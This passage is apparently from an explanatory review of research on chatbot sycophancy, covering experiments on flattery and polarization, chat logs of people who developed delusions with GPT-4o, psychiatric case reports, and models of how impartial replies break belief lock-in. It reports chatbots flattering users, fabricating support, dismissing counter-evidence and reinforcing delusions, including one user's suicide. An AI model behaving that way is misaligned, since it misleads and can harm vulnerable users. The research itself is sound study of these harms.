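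Participants who got the endorsement felt more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and by 1.04 points in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, by about half a point in the live conversations. One experiment varied whether the reply's tone was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Another varied whether people were told that the reply came from a person or from an AI. Neither change significantly altered how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, although people trusted the reply less if they thought an AI had written it.

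These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much approval raised people's opinion of themselves and how much disapproval lowered it. Across the three experiments, the averages we calculated from the published percentages were between 5.1 and 5.3 for people who received approval and between 3.3 and 4.2 for people who received disapproval.

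*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, did include a neutral chatbot. It reports that, in a single conversation each, sycophantic AI did not make the 1,099 participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than neutral AI did. This suggests that criticism produced much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found, although blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right.

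Cheng and colleagues heard from only one side of each conflict, so they did not measure whether the two sides moved apart. If both people consulted a chatbot and then rated how right they were at 5.2 out of 7, both would think they were more right than wrong.

### Growing confident in the wrong rule

Batista and Griffiths tested their model with a version of Wason's number task. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, which was that all three numbers were even. GPT-5.1 then showed each person two more sequences that were meant to help. After each of the three sequences, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

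The groups differed in how the chatbot picked its sequences. For someone who guessed "increasing by 2", the sequence 8, 10, 12 would be confirming and 2, 8, 14 would be disconfirming.

| How the chatbot picked sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
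| No instructions (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth chatbot, with instructions to praise people's thinking but none about picking sequences, led 11.8% to the rule.

Dropout was uneven, with final confidence ratings missing for 16.1% of people who saw random sequences but only 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones. People may have quit because the random sequences baffled them, which would make that group look more successful than it was. But this can't explain the main result. Even if a fifth of the group had quit and none of them would have found the rule, the group's success rate would still be about 24%, four times the rate with the default chatbot. If everyone with a missing rating had kept the same confidence, the average fall in confidence would still be about 48 points.

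Most people who saw random sequences didn't find the rule either, but they seem to have realized that they hadn't. People with the default chatbot became slightly more confident in guesses that were nearly always wrong. This is what Batista and Griffiths's model predicts for an individual user.

The experiment doesn't test whether users' beliefs move apart, though. Everyone started from the same three numbers, and many probably made similar guesses, so they could all get stuck on "increasing by 2" without polarizing. Nobody attempted the task without a chatbot, so we know that the default chatbot was worse than random examples, but not whether it was worse than no help.

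### Opposite leanings, closer choices

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, directly measured how far apart people were. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten decisions from a set of 30. They took the set from other economists' research so that they couldn't favour tasks likely to produce a particular result. The decisions included sharing money with a stranger, forecasting the stock market, saying what they would pay for two bags of coffee, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

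Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving the stranger a little money or a lot. Some then decided immediately, while others first talked with a chatbot for about three minutes, normally opening by telling it their leaning. The baseline chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with instructions that made it resemble ChatGPT. A more sycophantic version also had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning.

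Most of the considerations the baseline chatbot raised (62%) supported the user's leaning, but chatting with it brought people's choices closer together. The average choices of people with opposite leanings were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat and 0.81 apart after a baseline chat, about a fifth less. Both sides moved by about the same amount.

The gap narrowed on 25 of the 30 tasks, and the narrowing was at least marginally significant on ten of them. The gap widened by a marginally significant amount on only one task, which measured what people would pay for the coffee. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 30 tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann also grouped the tasks by whether they were moral, financial, strategic, risky or complex, and by whether they had a correct answer. The gap did not widen on average in any of these groups.

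With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of considerations supported the user, and the gap was 1.00 standard deviations, about the same as without a chat. Sycophancy removed nearly all of the convergence but didn't push people apart, though the margin of error allows a widening of up to about 0.04 standard deviations. If the effect follows a straight line through the two chatbots' results, people would start to move apart once about 80% of considerations supported the user. The sycophantic political chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' experiments may well have passed that point.

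Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap. Only 10% predicted a convergence at least as large as the one that occurred. Conlon and Schwardmann may have encouraged the wrong answer by bringing up sycophancy first and asking the experts to assume that the chatbot was sycophantic. They also used a slightly different measure in the survey, on which the convergence was 0.13 standard deviations instead of 0.22.

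Conlon and Schwardmann checked whether their chatbot was unusually balanced by sending the standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model raised more supporting than opposing considerations, but about three quarters were less one-sided than the baseline chatbot, and none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version. The newer models were no more sycophantic than those from 2024. Ordinary assistants would therefore probably have had a similar effect on these decisions. But the comparison covers only the first reply, so it doesn't show whether an assistant becomes more agreeable as the conversation goes on.

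### Do people allow for flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn from the chatbot's information while discounting the flattery they expect. Suppose two people must each choose a number between 0 and 100, and one favours 30 and the other 70. The chatbot has information that points to 50, and both people would give this information as much weight as their own view. An honest chatbot would move them to 40 and 60, halving the gap between them.

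Now suppose the chatbot shades its advice by 10 points towards each user's view, so that it recommends 40 to one and 60 to the other. If they expect this, they add or subtract the 10 points and still end up at 40 and 60. If the chatbot shades by 20 points when they expect only 10, they end up at 35 and 65. In general,

final gap = 20 + (actual shading − expected shading)

In this account, people are misled only by flattery they don't expect. That would explain why a chatbot resembling a familiar product moved people's views closer together, and why a more sycophantic one had less effect.

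But the example also shows that convergence doesn't prove users are discounting the advice. If the two users expected no shading, a chatbot that shaded its advice by 10 points would still narrow the gap from 40 points to 30. It would widen the gap only if it shaded its advice by more than 20 points.

The vaccine model gives a rough idea of how naive users would have moved. Suppose two naive users are equally far from 50% on opposite sides, and their chatbot fabricates support for their views at some rate. After one reply, they will on average be closer together if that rate is below one in five and further apart if it is higher. If an impartial chatbot would have raised supporting and opposing considerations equally often, the baseline chatbot's supporting share of 62% corresponds to a rate of about one in four, and the more sycophantic chatbot's 77% to just over one in two. Naive users should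 therefore have moved slightly apart with the baseline chatbot and clearly apart with the more sycophantic one.

Neither happened, so participants either discounted the flattery or learned something not measured by counting considerations. On tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The choices of people with opposite leanings also converged more when the chatbot stated more objective facts.

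Another possible explanation is that chatting gave people time to reconsider, since those who didn't chat went straight to their decision. Conlon and Schwardmann found no link between the length of a chat and convergence, but this is a weak test because all chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes. People who talked with the more sycophantic chatbot had as much time and didn't converge, though its flattery might have cancelled the benefit of reflection.

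If people discount flattery, those with more experience of AI should be better at it. People who used AI at least weekly did converge more. But they also rated the conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful, so they may have converged more because they paid more attention to the advice.

Other experiments give reason to doubt that people consciously discount flattery. Rathje and colleagues found that participants considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called sycophantic chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the replies had more effect on those who thought the chatbot was objective. People might still give little weight to a chatbot's agreement without thinking of it as bias, as many do with a polite friend's. Discounting is plausible, but Conlon and Schwardmann did not measure how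 much flattery their participants expected.

Discounting also works only if the advice still depends on the facts. Like the informed users in Chandra and colleagues' model, someone who knows that a chatbot always fabricates support for her view can ignore its agreement, but she can't learn anything from it.

### When the chatbot changes its position

A feedback loop requires the assistant to change too. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in both the participants and the assistant. The researchers assigned each of 266 people a controversial topic, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for children. Most participants then discussed their topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to start by opposing their view. A control group instead read an opposing statement and could search the web.

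On a five-point scale, people's ratings changed by an average of 0.87 points after talking with a standard chatbot and 0.93 after talking with one that knew personal details about them. The control group's ratings changed by 0.75 points, so conversation added little. The chatbot's position moved further, by 1.19 points in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalized one. The gap between person and chatbot narrowed in 133 of 166 conversations, in 89 of them mainly because the chatbot moved.

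This convergence between a person and a chatbot is compatible with divergence between people. Someone who favours GPS trackers and someone who opposes them will each tend to end up with a chatbot that has moved towards their own view. The tests of assistants described earlier mostly used simulated users, and this experiment shows that an assistant also adapts to real ones, even when it is initially instructed to disagree. It provides much less evidence that the person's belief changes in response. The conversations may have been too short to show what happens once the chatbot agrees with the person.

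### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the main results for single conversations.

| Experiment | Chatbot | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Instructions to affirm | Chat about pets | Political attitudes 2.7 points more extreme |
| Rathje and colleagues | No special instructions | Chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity |
| Cheng and colleagues (live chat) | Affirmed the user | Critical chatbot | People felt more in the right, by 1 point out of 7 |
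| Ibrahim and colleagues | Instructions to affirm | Neutral chatbot | No more blame for the other person |
| Batista and Griffiths | No special instructions | Random examples | Fewer found the rule, and confidence rose instead of falling |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Resembled ChatGPT | No chat | Choices 0.22 standard deviations closer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Extra instructions to reassure | No chat | No clear change |

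The findings conflict much less once we separate chatbots told to flatter from those that weren't. No experiment here found that an ordinary chatbot pushed people with opposing views further apart. Batista and Griffiths's default chatbot comes closest, but they measured people's confidence and success at the task, rather than how far apart their views were.

The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. A moderately sycophantic chatbot can be worse than an impartial source but still better than nothing, because it mentions some things the user hadn't considered. Comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a disagreeable one exaggerates the effect of sycophancy. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, the two left people about 5 points apart in extremity, but nearly half of that difference came from the disagreeable chatbot making people more moderate.

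The topics differ too. Many people already have firm views on abortion or gun control, often as part of their identity, but few have a settled opinion about how many hours to spend training each of two imaginary horses, which was one of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may have stronger effects in politics and personal conflicts. But topic alone can't explain the disagreement, since the unprompted chatbot had no significant effect on extremity even when the topics were political. On some questions an ordinary assistant may pull everyone towards the same answer. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) mentions an argument by the data editor of the *Financial Times* that AI tends to move users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgment.

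The outcomes aren't equivalent either, because people can become more confident while their choices converge. After a baseline chat, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but their choices were closer to those of people who had leaned the other way. Measuring only confidence would have made the chatbot look more polarizing than it was.

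All of these conversations were short. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants received four or five replies on average, and Batista and Griffiths's participants saw two new sequences. In the vaccine model, a user needs about 17 replies on average to reach 99% certainty, even with a fully sycophantic chatbot. A small push in each reply could build up over a longer conversation, or the user could learn to ignore it.

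### Repeated conversations

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial in early 2026. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters. They chose from 16 topics, each about something possibly unwise that the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

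Participants' certainty about their own views stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks, and it was no higher with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. People with the sycophantic chatbot increasingly felt that it understood them. The gap between their inclination to ask it for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family also narrowed, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale relative to the neutral group. If people consulted their friends less as a result, their friends would have fewer chances to correct them, but participants spent no less time with others over the three weeks.

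Whether people would keep using a flattering chatbot depends on the alternatives. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions, 55% chose the sycophantic one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the baseline. People may like an agreeable assistant without wanting one more agreeable than those they already use.

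The three-week trial wasn't designed to detect lock-in on a particular claim. People could discuss a different problem in each session, and the chatbot had no record of earlier sessions. A user's belief about whether to end a friendship, for example, had little chance to strengthen over the 12 conversations, and the researchers didn't track it.

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) did track people's conviction on a single topic. In the study, 770 Italians had four conversations, a week apart, about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Each person discussed the same topic with the same model, one of four, every time. After each conversation, they rated the strength of their initial arguments from 1 to 100.

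People's conviction was stable. Those who started out highly convinced rarely became much less so, and few people jumped from one end of the scale to the other. Many still said the conversations had changed their opinion to some extent, so asking people whether an AI has influenced them may give a different result from tracking their conviction.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring a belief over repeated sessions, but it can't show whether the conversations made beliefs path-dependent. Carrillo and colleagues describe no comparison group that didn't talk with an AI, and participants rated their conviction in a topic, not the probability of a specific claim. In the first three rounds of each conversation, the website offered participants ready-made replies that questioned what the AI had said, which most assistants don't do. The conversations took place in spring 2025, with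 now-old models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so if that conversation had a large effect and their conviction then stayed stable for three weeks, the ratings would look the same as if it had no effect.

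## What do the chat logs of people who developed delusions show about lock-in?

None of these experiments followed one belief through hundreds of replies. The closest records come from people who became delusional while using a chatbot and later donated their logs. Unlike the simulated users in tests of assistants, these people could be harmed.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the logs of 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some of them had answered a call for volunteers about ways chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them. GPT-4o wrote 81% of the replies for which the logs record the model. Two people's logs contain almost half of all the messages.

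About half of the participants discussed their own pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the chatbot was sentient. After the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly, one participant came to believe they had invented a way to see the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

Moore and colleagues had a language model label every message. On average across participants, the chatbot praised or encouraged the user in 65% of its messages, described the user or their ideas as highly significant in 37.5%, and explained away counter-evidence in 2.7%.

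The first figure, for praise, is the most reliable. In a sample that people also rated, most raters agreed with the labelling model on 15 of the 18 messages it had marked as praise, but on only four of the 13 it had marked as claims of great significance. The true rate of such claims may be nearer one in eight, although the raters often disagreed with one another about them. The sample contained no clear case of dismissed counter-evidence, so the accuracy of the 2.7% is unknown. That figure is also a share of all messages, so it may be low because counter-evidence seldom came up. When one participant brought articles and accounts from acquaintances that contradicted the chatbot's claims about AI sentience, the chatbot dismissed them.

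### Four paths of influence

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Ashish Mehta and colleagues used nearly the same set of messages to study who was influencing whom. They labelled a message as endorsing a delusion if its writer seemed to believe something impossible or extremely implausible. The label applied to 15% of the people's messages and 29% of the chatbots'.

In their model, a delusional message can make later ones more likely along four paths: from the person to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the person, and from each to their own later messages. Each path has a strength and a rate of decay. A delusional message adds one unit to a running total for its path, and the total shrinks by a fixed proportion each time the party being influenced takes a turn. The total, multiplied by the path's strength, is then added to the log-odds that the next message endorses a delusion.

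The table gives the estimates. The third column follows from the first two, because one turn of decay has already occurred by the next message.

| Path | Strength | Half-life (turns) | Effect on the odds for the next message | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to person | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | 0.38 |
| Person to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | 0.39 |
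| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | 1.09 |

When neither side has recently written anything delusional, a typical chatbot in these logs has a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion in its next message. If the person then writes something delusional, that chance rises to 21%, but most of this effect is gone a turn later. The chatbot's effect on the person starts out weaker but fades more slowly, and from the third turn on it is the larger of the two.

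A single delusional message from the person has more total effect than one from the chatbot, although the chatbot's influence lasts longer, as Mehta and colleagues report. Added up over all later turns, the person's message adds about 1.6 to the chatbot's log-odds, while the chatbot's message adds about 0.9 to the person's. The chatbot's average influence is higher (0.38 against 0.24) largely because chatbots endorsed delusions more often, and the margins of error for those two averages overlap.

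The chatbot's influence on itself raised the odds of a delusional message at least sevenfold in about a quarter of the chatbots' messages. The person's influence on themselves had an effect that large in only 3% of the people's messages.

### How brief influences add up

Even with a half-life of two and a half turns, the influence of delusional messages can build up over a conversation of hundreds of messages if each new one arrives before the last one's influence has faded.

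If we ignore the person's influence, the chance that the typical chatbot's next message is delusional rises from 7% to 17% after one delusional message of its own, to 42% after three in a row, and to 60% after five. If the five messages had come ten turns apart, the chance after the fifth would be only 18%, because each would have lost more than 90% of its influence before the next.

The model measures time in turns rather than hours, so in it, someone who sleeps for eight hours and then resumes the same conversation loses none of the accumulated influence.

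Such a run can sustain itself only if the chatbot follows its own earlier messages strongly enough. At the average strength of 1.25, it can't. After a long unbroken run of delusional messages, the next has an 81% chance of being delusional too. But when only 81% of messages are delusional, the chance for later ones drops to 67%, then to 53%, and it keeps falling. At a strength of 1.65, a chatbot that endorses delusions in 90% of its messages tends to stay at 90%, and one that does so in 14% tends to stay at 14%. Chance early in the conversation could decide which rate it settles into, as with the two valleys in Ghosh and colleagues' model.

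This rough calculation leaves out random variation, which would eventually end any run. But a strength of 1.65 is only one standard deviation above the average in these logs. On these estimates, some but not all of the conversations could have been locked in for a long time.

Most of the formal models cannot represent this, because they carry over only the user's belief from one round to the next.

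### Does the chatbot's message cause the person's?

To test whether the chatbots influenced people, Mehta and colleagues removed the path from chatbot to person and refitted the model, which then predicted people's messages significantly worse. The chatbot's recent messages therefore help predict what the person will write next, even after accounting for the person's own earlier messages.

Economists call this Granger causality. The name is misleading because prediction over time doesn't establish cause. A thermometer reading helps predict how ill a patient will be tomorrow, but the thermometer doesn't cause the illness. A chatbot that mirrors its user may likewise help predict his delusions without causing them. Suppose a man who hasn't slept for two days writes an excited message about his theory that a labeller wouldn't quite call delusional. The chatbot elaborates it into a delusional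 claim, and he agrees. The chatbot's message would be the first one labelled delusional, even though the man's state of mind may have produced both that message and his agreement.

Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Many had started with practical tasks and drifted into grand theories or emotional support, and some described sleep deprivation, financial loss and strained relationships during the episode. Any of these problems could be a result of the delusion, a cause of it, or both.

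The labels also contain errors. According to most human raters, about a third of the user messages that the labelling model marked as delusional were not, and the model missed a fifth of those that were. The model labelled each message using the three before it as context. A reply like "yes, exactly" needs that context, but a delusional message from the chatbot can then affect the label on the person's reply, which could make the chatbot's influence look stronger than it was.

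The same doubt applies to the chatbot's influence on itself. If a user sets up a mystical role-play at the start, the chatbot's delusional messages will cluster together even if none of them affects the next. But Geng and colleagues found in controlled tests that accumulated text changes a model's answers, which is independent support for such an influence. Mehta and colleagues point out that inducing delusions in an experiment would be unethical, but that objection applies only to experiments on people. Researchers could delete a chatbot's earlier delusional replies from a log, have the same model answer again, and see what changes.

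The evidence is also limited because everyone in the sample reported harm, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Without logs from people who received the same flattery but didn't become delusional, the study can't show how often flattery leads to delusion, or whether 65% is an unusual rate of praise for GPT-4o. The logs can't show path dependence directly either, because each one records only one course of events.

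### Would it have happened anyway?

Some psychiatrists suspect that many of these people would have become delusional whatever the chatbot wrote. Delusions have long involved the technology of the day. Some people believed that the television was sending them messages, for example, but television did not cause their illness.

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient whose chat logs they had read. She was 26, had never been psychotic, took a prescription stimulant and had just gone 36 hours without sleep. She began asking GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. It told her that it could not replace him, but also that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". She was in hospital within hours, and her delusions cleared up with antipsychotic medication.

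Three months later she was off the antipsychotic, back on the stimulant and short of sleep, and she again believed she was in touch with her brother. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that this second episode arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. But they conclude from the logs of the first episode that the chatbot had helped to form her delusions in a way that a television cannot. *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, 2026) describes a similar argument by other psychiatrists, who point out that chatbots mirror a user's language, tailor their replies and avoid contradiction.

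*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, which makes his delusions harder to attribute to causes other than the chatbot. Over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. But mania often first appears at about his age, and a single case can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

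Hospital records allow a limited comparison. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients at one American medical centre and found 28 in whom chatbot use seemed to have worsened psychosis. It was a first psychotic episode for 61% of them, compared with 18% of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

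That difference would arise if chatbots brought on new illness, if people in the early stages of psychosis were more easily drawn in, or if doctors asked more questions about a first episode. Most of the 28 had already had some psychiatric treatment. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only three, but they worked from doctors' notes and did not have the conversations.

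The donated logs come without medical records. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, a planned study with Stanford will compare patients' logs with their psychiatric histories. For now, the evidence best fits the explanation that chatbots made an emerging illness worse. It seems unlikely that they made no difference, but the evidence doesn't rule that out.

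### In the text or in the person

If the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages matters as much as the estimates suggest, part of the lock-in comes from the text of the conversation. Starting a new conversation clears that text, but this may not help people.

Clearing it also requires the user's cooperation. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into one new conversation after another, revising it along the way. Others devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from session to session. A memory system's saved notes could carry it over without any effort by the user.

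The logs provide much less information about what stays with the person after a conversation ends. Mehta and colleagues reset every influence to zero at the start of each conversation, so only the person's usual tendency to write delusional messages carries over in their model. They also assume that this tendency is constant, although most of the logs with dates cover more than a year, long enough for a person's convictions to have changed a great deal.

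The labels record what people wrote, so a half-life of 2.4 turns does not mean that a belief fades that quickly. Someone who is certain that a chatbot is conscious can still send it messages that don't mention that belief, such as a request for a recipe.

The two patients' cases are better evidence of whether delusions outlast the conversations. The woman's belief about her brother came back after three months, in new conversations with a less compliant model, so clearing the earlier text had not removed it. The student's delusions resolved gradually after he left hospital, and seven months later he had no symptoms and a full-time job. He had received treatment, and episodes of mania usually end, so his recovery doesn't show that stopping the conversations was enough.

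## Which interventions should break lock-in, according to the models?

The donated logs can't show what would have helped these people, but anyone can rerun a model with a different assistant and count how many users still end up wrong. In the fair process, the assistant's items follow the user's stated view. Assuming vaccines are safe, half of the users who start at 50% become certain that they are dangerous if there is no intervention.

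### Randomizing the first replies

The assistant could toss a coin to decide whether to open with an item for or against vaccines, whatever the user has said. Normally, a user who opens with "dangerous" ends up wrongly certain 52% of the time, and one who opens with "safe" 48%. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, the figures are 74% and 26%. The coin toss makes all of these 50%, so the user's opening no longer affects her chance of ending up wrong. It changes which users end up wrong but not how many, because the coin is as likely to mislead a user as to help her.

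Picking the first item by coin flip can even do harm in Rabin and Schrag's model, because people's beliefs there depend heavily on the first item they see. An impartial first item points to the truth 60% of the time, while one picked by coin flip does so only 50% of the time. Someone who misreads half of all evidence against her current belief ends up certain of the wrong answer 34% of the time if all her news is impartial, but 40% of the time if a coin flip picks the first item.

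Early replies reduce the number of errors only if they carry information about the world. Suppose the first ten replies are impartial, and the assistant then goes back to following the user's stated view. From that point on, her belief is a fair process again, so her chance of ending up wrong equals the probability she gives to "dangerous" after the tenth reply. The table shows this chance for each possible result of the ten replies.

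| Favourable items among the ten | How often this happens | Chance of ending up wrong from there | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 16.7% | 7% | 1.1% |
| 7 | 21.5% | 16% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 25.1% | 31% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 20.1% | 50% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 69% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 84% | 3.5% |
| 2 or fewer | 1.2% | 93% | 1.1% |

The contributions add up to about 35%, down from 50%. Twenty impartial replies would lower the figure to 26%, fifty to 11% and a hundred to 3%. Stronger evidence lowers it much faster. One impartial item with likelihoods of 9/10 and 1/10 reduces it to 18%, compared with 26% for twenty of the weak replies.

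Ten early impartial replies help even more if a fully sycophantic chatbot takes over afterwards, because the chatbot amplifies whichever way a user already leans. After the ten replies, 63% of users lean the right way and 17% lean the wrong way. About 28% end up wrong after the sycophantic chatbot takes over.

The same ten replies help much less if they come late. At the start of the conversation, they raise the user's chance of ending up right from 50% to 65%, but once the user is 99.2% sure that vaccines are dangerous, they raise it only from 0.8% to 3.3%.

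### Impartial replies throughout

An assistant could instead mix impartial replies into the whole conversation. Whether this rescues someone who is already wrong depends on what she sees once she is nearly certain. By then she says "dangerous" almost every time, so the replies that follow her view are favourable to vaccines 40% of the time. Impartial replies are favourable 60% of the time. If a share *s* of all replies are impartial, favourable items arrive with probability

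0.6*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*) = 0.4 + 0.2*s*

This is more than half only when *s* is more than half. Her certainty tends to grow when *s* is below half, but when *s* is above half, it declines and she eventually reaches the truth.

Log-odds give the general rule. Each item moves her log-odds by 0.41 in one direction or the other. An impartial reply therefore moves them by 0.08 towards the truth on average, because 60% of such items point one way and 40% the other. A reply that follows her false view moves them by 0.08 away from it. False certainty is unstable when

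*s* × (average push of impartial replies towards the truth) > (1 − *s*) × (average push of the other replies away from it)

If impartial replies and the other replies push equally hard, the threshold share of impartial replies is one half. If the impartial replies instead report large trials, with likelihoods of 9/10 and 1/10, and the other replies stay as weak as before, each impartial reply shifts the log-odds by 1.76 on average, and one in 23 is enough. Against a fully sycophantic chatbot that fabricates its evidence, the threshold is five replies in six when the impartial evidence is weak and about one in five when it is strong.

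A smaller share still helps undecided people. The next table gives the chance that a user who starts at 50% becomes permanently certain of the wrong answer when every item is weak.

| Share of impartial replies | Chance of lasting false certainty |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 25% | 29% |
| 40% | 13% |
| More than 50% | 0% |

Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. When 60% of replies are impartial, a user who is 99.2% sure of the wrong answer needs about 270 replies on average to get back to 50%, compared with 60 when all replies are impartial.

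These figures also assume that she reads each item correctly. Someone who misreads more than one in six unwelcome items can stay wrong even if every reply is impartial, at least when the evidence is this weak. Mixing in items picked by coin flip would slow her drift towards certainty but never reverse it, because on average those items don't move her belief in either direction.

### Three kinds of long run

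In economics, *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) gives a general version of this rule. It studies a learner who repeatedly draws one of two hypotheses from her current belief, acts as if it were true, and updates on what happens. The vaccine user does the same when she states a view drawn from her belief and reads the reply. If the two hypotheses lead to different actions, the learner's long-run belief depends on which hypothesis the evidence favors, on average, after each action.

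| Average push after "safe" | Average push after "dangerous" | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "safe" | Towards "dangerous" | Certain of one or the other, depending on early chance |
| Towards "safe" | Towards "safe" | Certain that vaccines are safe |
| Towards "dangerous" | Towards "safe" | Never settles |

Dai and colleagues call the rows self-confirming, uniform dominance and self-defeating. Raising the share of impartial replies above one half moves the vaccine user from the self-confirming row to the uniform dominance row. Their example of the self-defeating row is a firm that underestimates how strongly its customers react to prices. It sells less than expected at the high price and concludes that the low price is better. It then sells more than expected at the low price and concludes that the high price is better, so it switches between the two forever.

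### Contradicting the user

Developers might try to reduce sycophancy by making an assistant argue back. Suppose the assistant presents an item against what the user has just said in some share of its replies, and follows her view as before in the rest. If she is wrongly certain, those opposing items all favour vaccines, and her certainty becomes unstable once more than one reply in six contains one.

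But the same calculation applies to a user who is rightly certain that vaccines are safe. She gets unfavourable items instead, and her certainty also becomes unstable at one in six. Below that share, half of all users still end up wrong, as they did without the contradictions. Above it, users are in the self-defeating row and nobody stays certain of anything. If the assistant contradicts every message, a user spends about two-thirds of a long conversation between 40% and 60% confident, whether or not vaccines are safe. This would protect her from delusions but also prevent her from learning anything.

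Requiring the contradictions to be true helps somewhat. Suppose the assistant has two real items to choose from each day, as in Chandra and colleagues' model, and looks for one that contradicts the user. If she believes vaccines are dangerous, it finds one 84% of the time, but if she believes they are safe, it finds one only 64% of the time, because most of the facts favour vaccines. Certainty that vaccines are dangerous becomes unstable when the assistant tries to contradict her in 23% of its replies, while certainty that they are safe becomes unstable only at 42%. Between those two shares, she always reaches the truth.

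This protection depends on facts being scarce, as it does with the selective chatbot. With ten items to choose from, both thresholds fall to about 17%, so a real assistant can't correct people reliably just by disagreeing with them. It has to choose its evidence without regard to what they think, or at least report how much evidence there is on each side.

This fits the result of Batista and Griffiths's number task, where random examples worked better than contradictory ones. In their analysis, if all replies are impartial, a user who hasn't thought of the right answer ends up with whichever of her hypotheses predicts the evidence best.

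### Why a little opposition is enough in an urn

In other models of path dependence, a small amount of opposition is enough to break lock-in. In 1949 the mathematician Bernard Friedman modified Pólya's urn so that each draw also adds balls of the other colour. Suppose someone draws a red ball and returns it with 1,000 new red balls and one black one, and does the reverse after drawing a black ball. The share of red balls always converges to one half, though Pemantle notes that many people expect such an urn to behave much like Pólya's.

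If 90% of the balls are red, the next draw adds balls that are on average 89.92% red, which lowers the share very slightly. Pólya's rule doesn't pull the share toward any particular value, so any steady pull, however weak, eventually determines where it settles. Alves and Rosales (2025) prove in *Friedman vs. Pólya* that if each draw follows Friedman's rule with some fixed probability and Pólya's rule otherwise, the share still converges to one half, no matter how small that probability is.

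Shares approach one half very slowly. In Alves and Rosales's simulations, which apply Friedman's rule to 5% of draws, shares are visibly clustering around one half after 20 million draws, but not all have reached it. I estimate from the average pull that the expected distance from one half falls by half each time the number of draws grows about 1,400-fold. If each draw instead added 1,000 balls of the drawn color and one of the other, halving the distance would take more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws.

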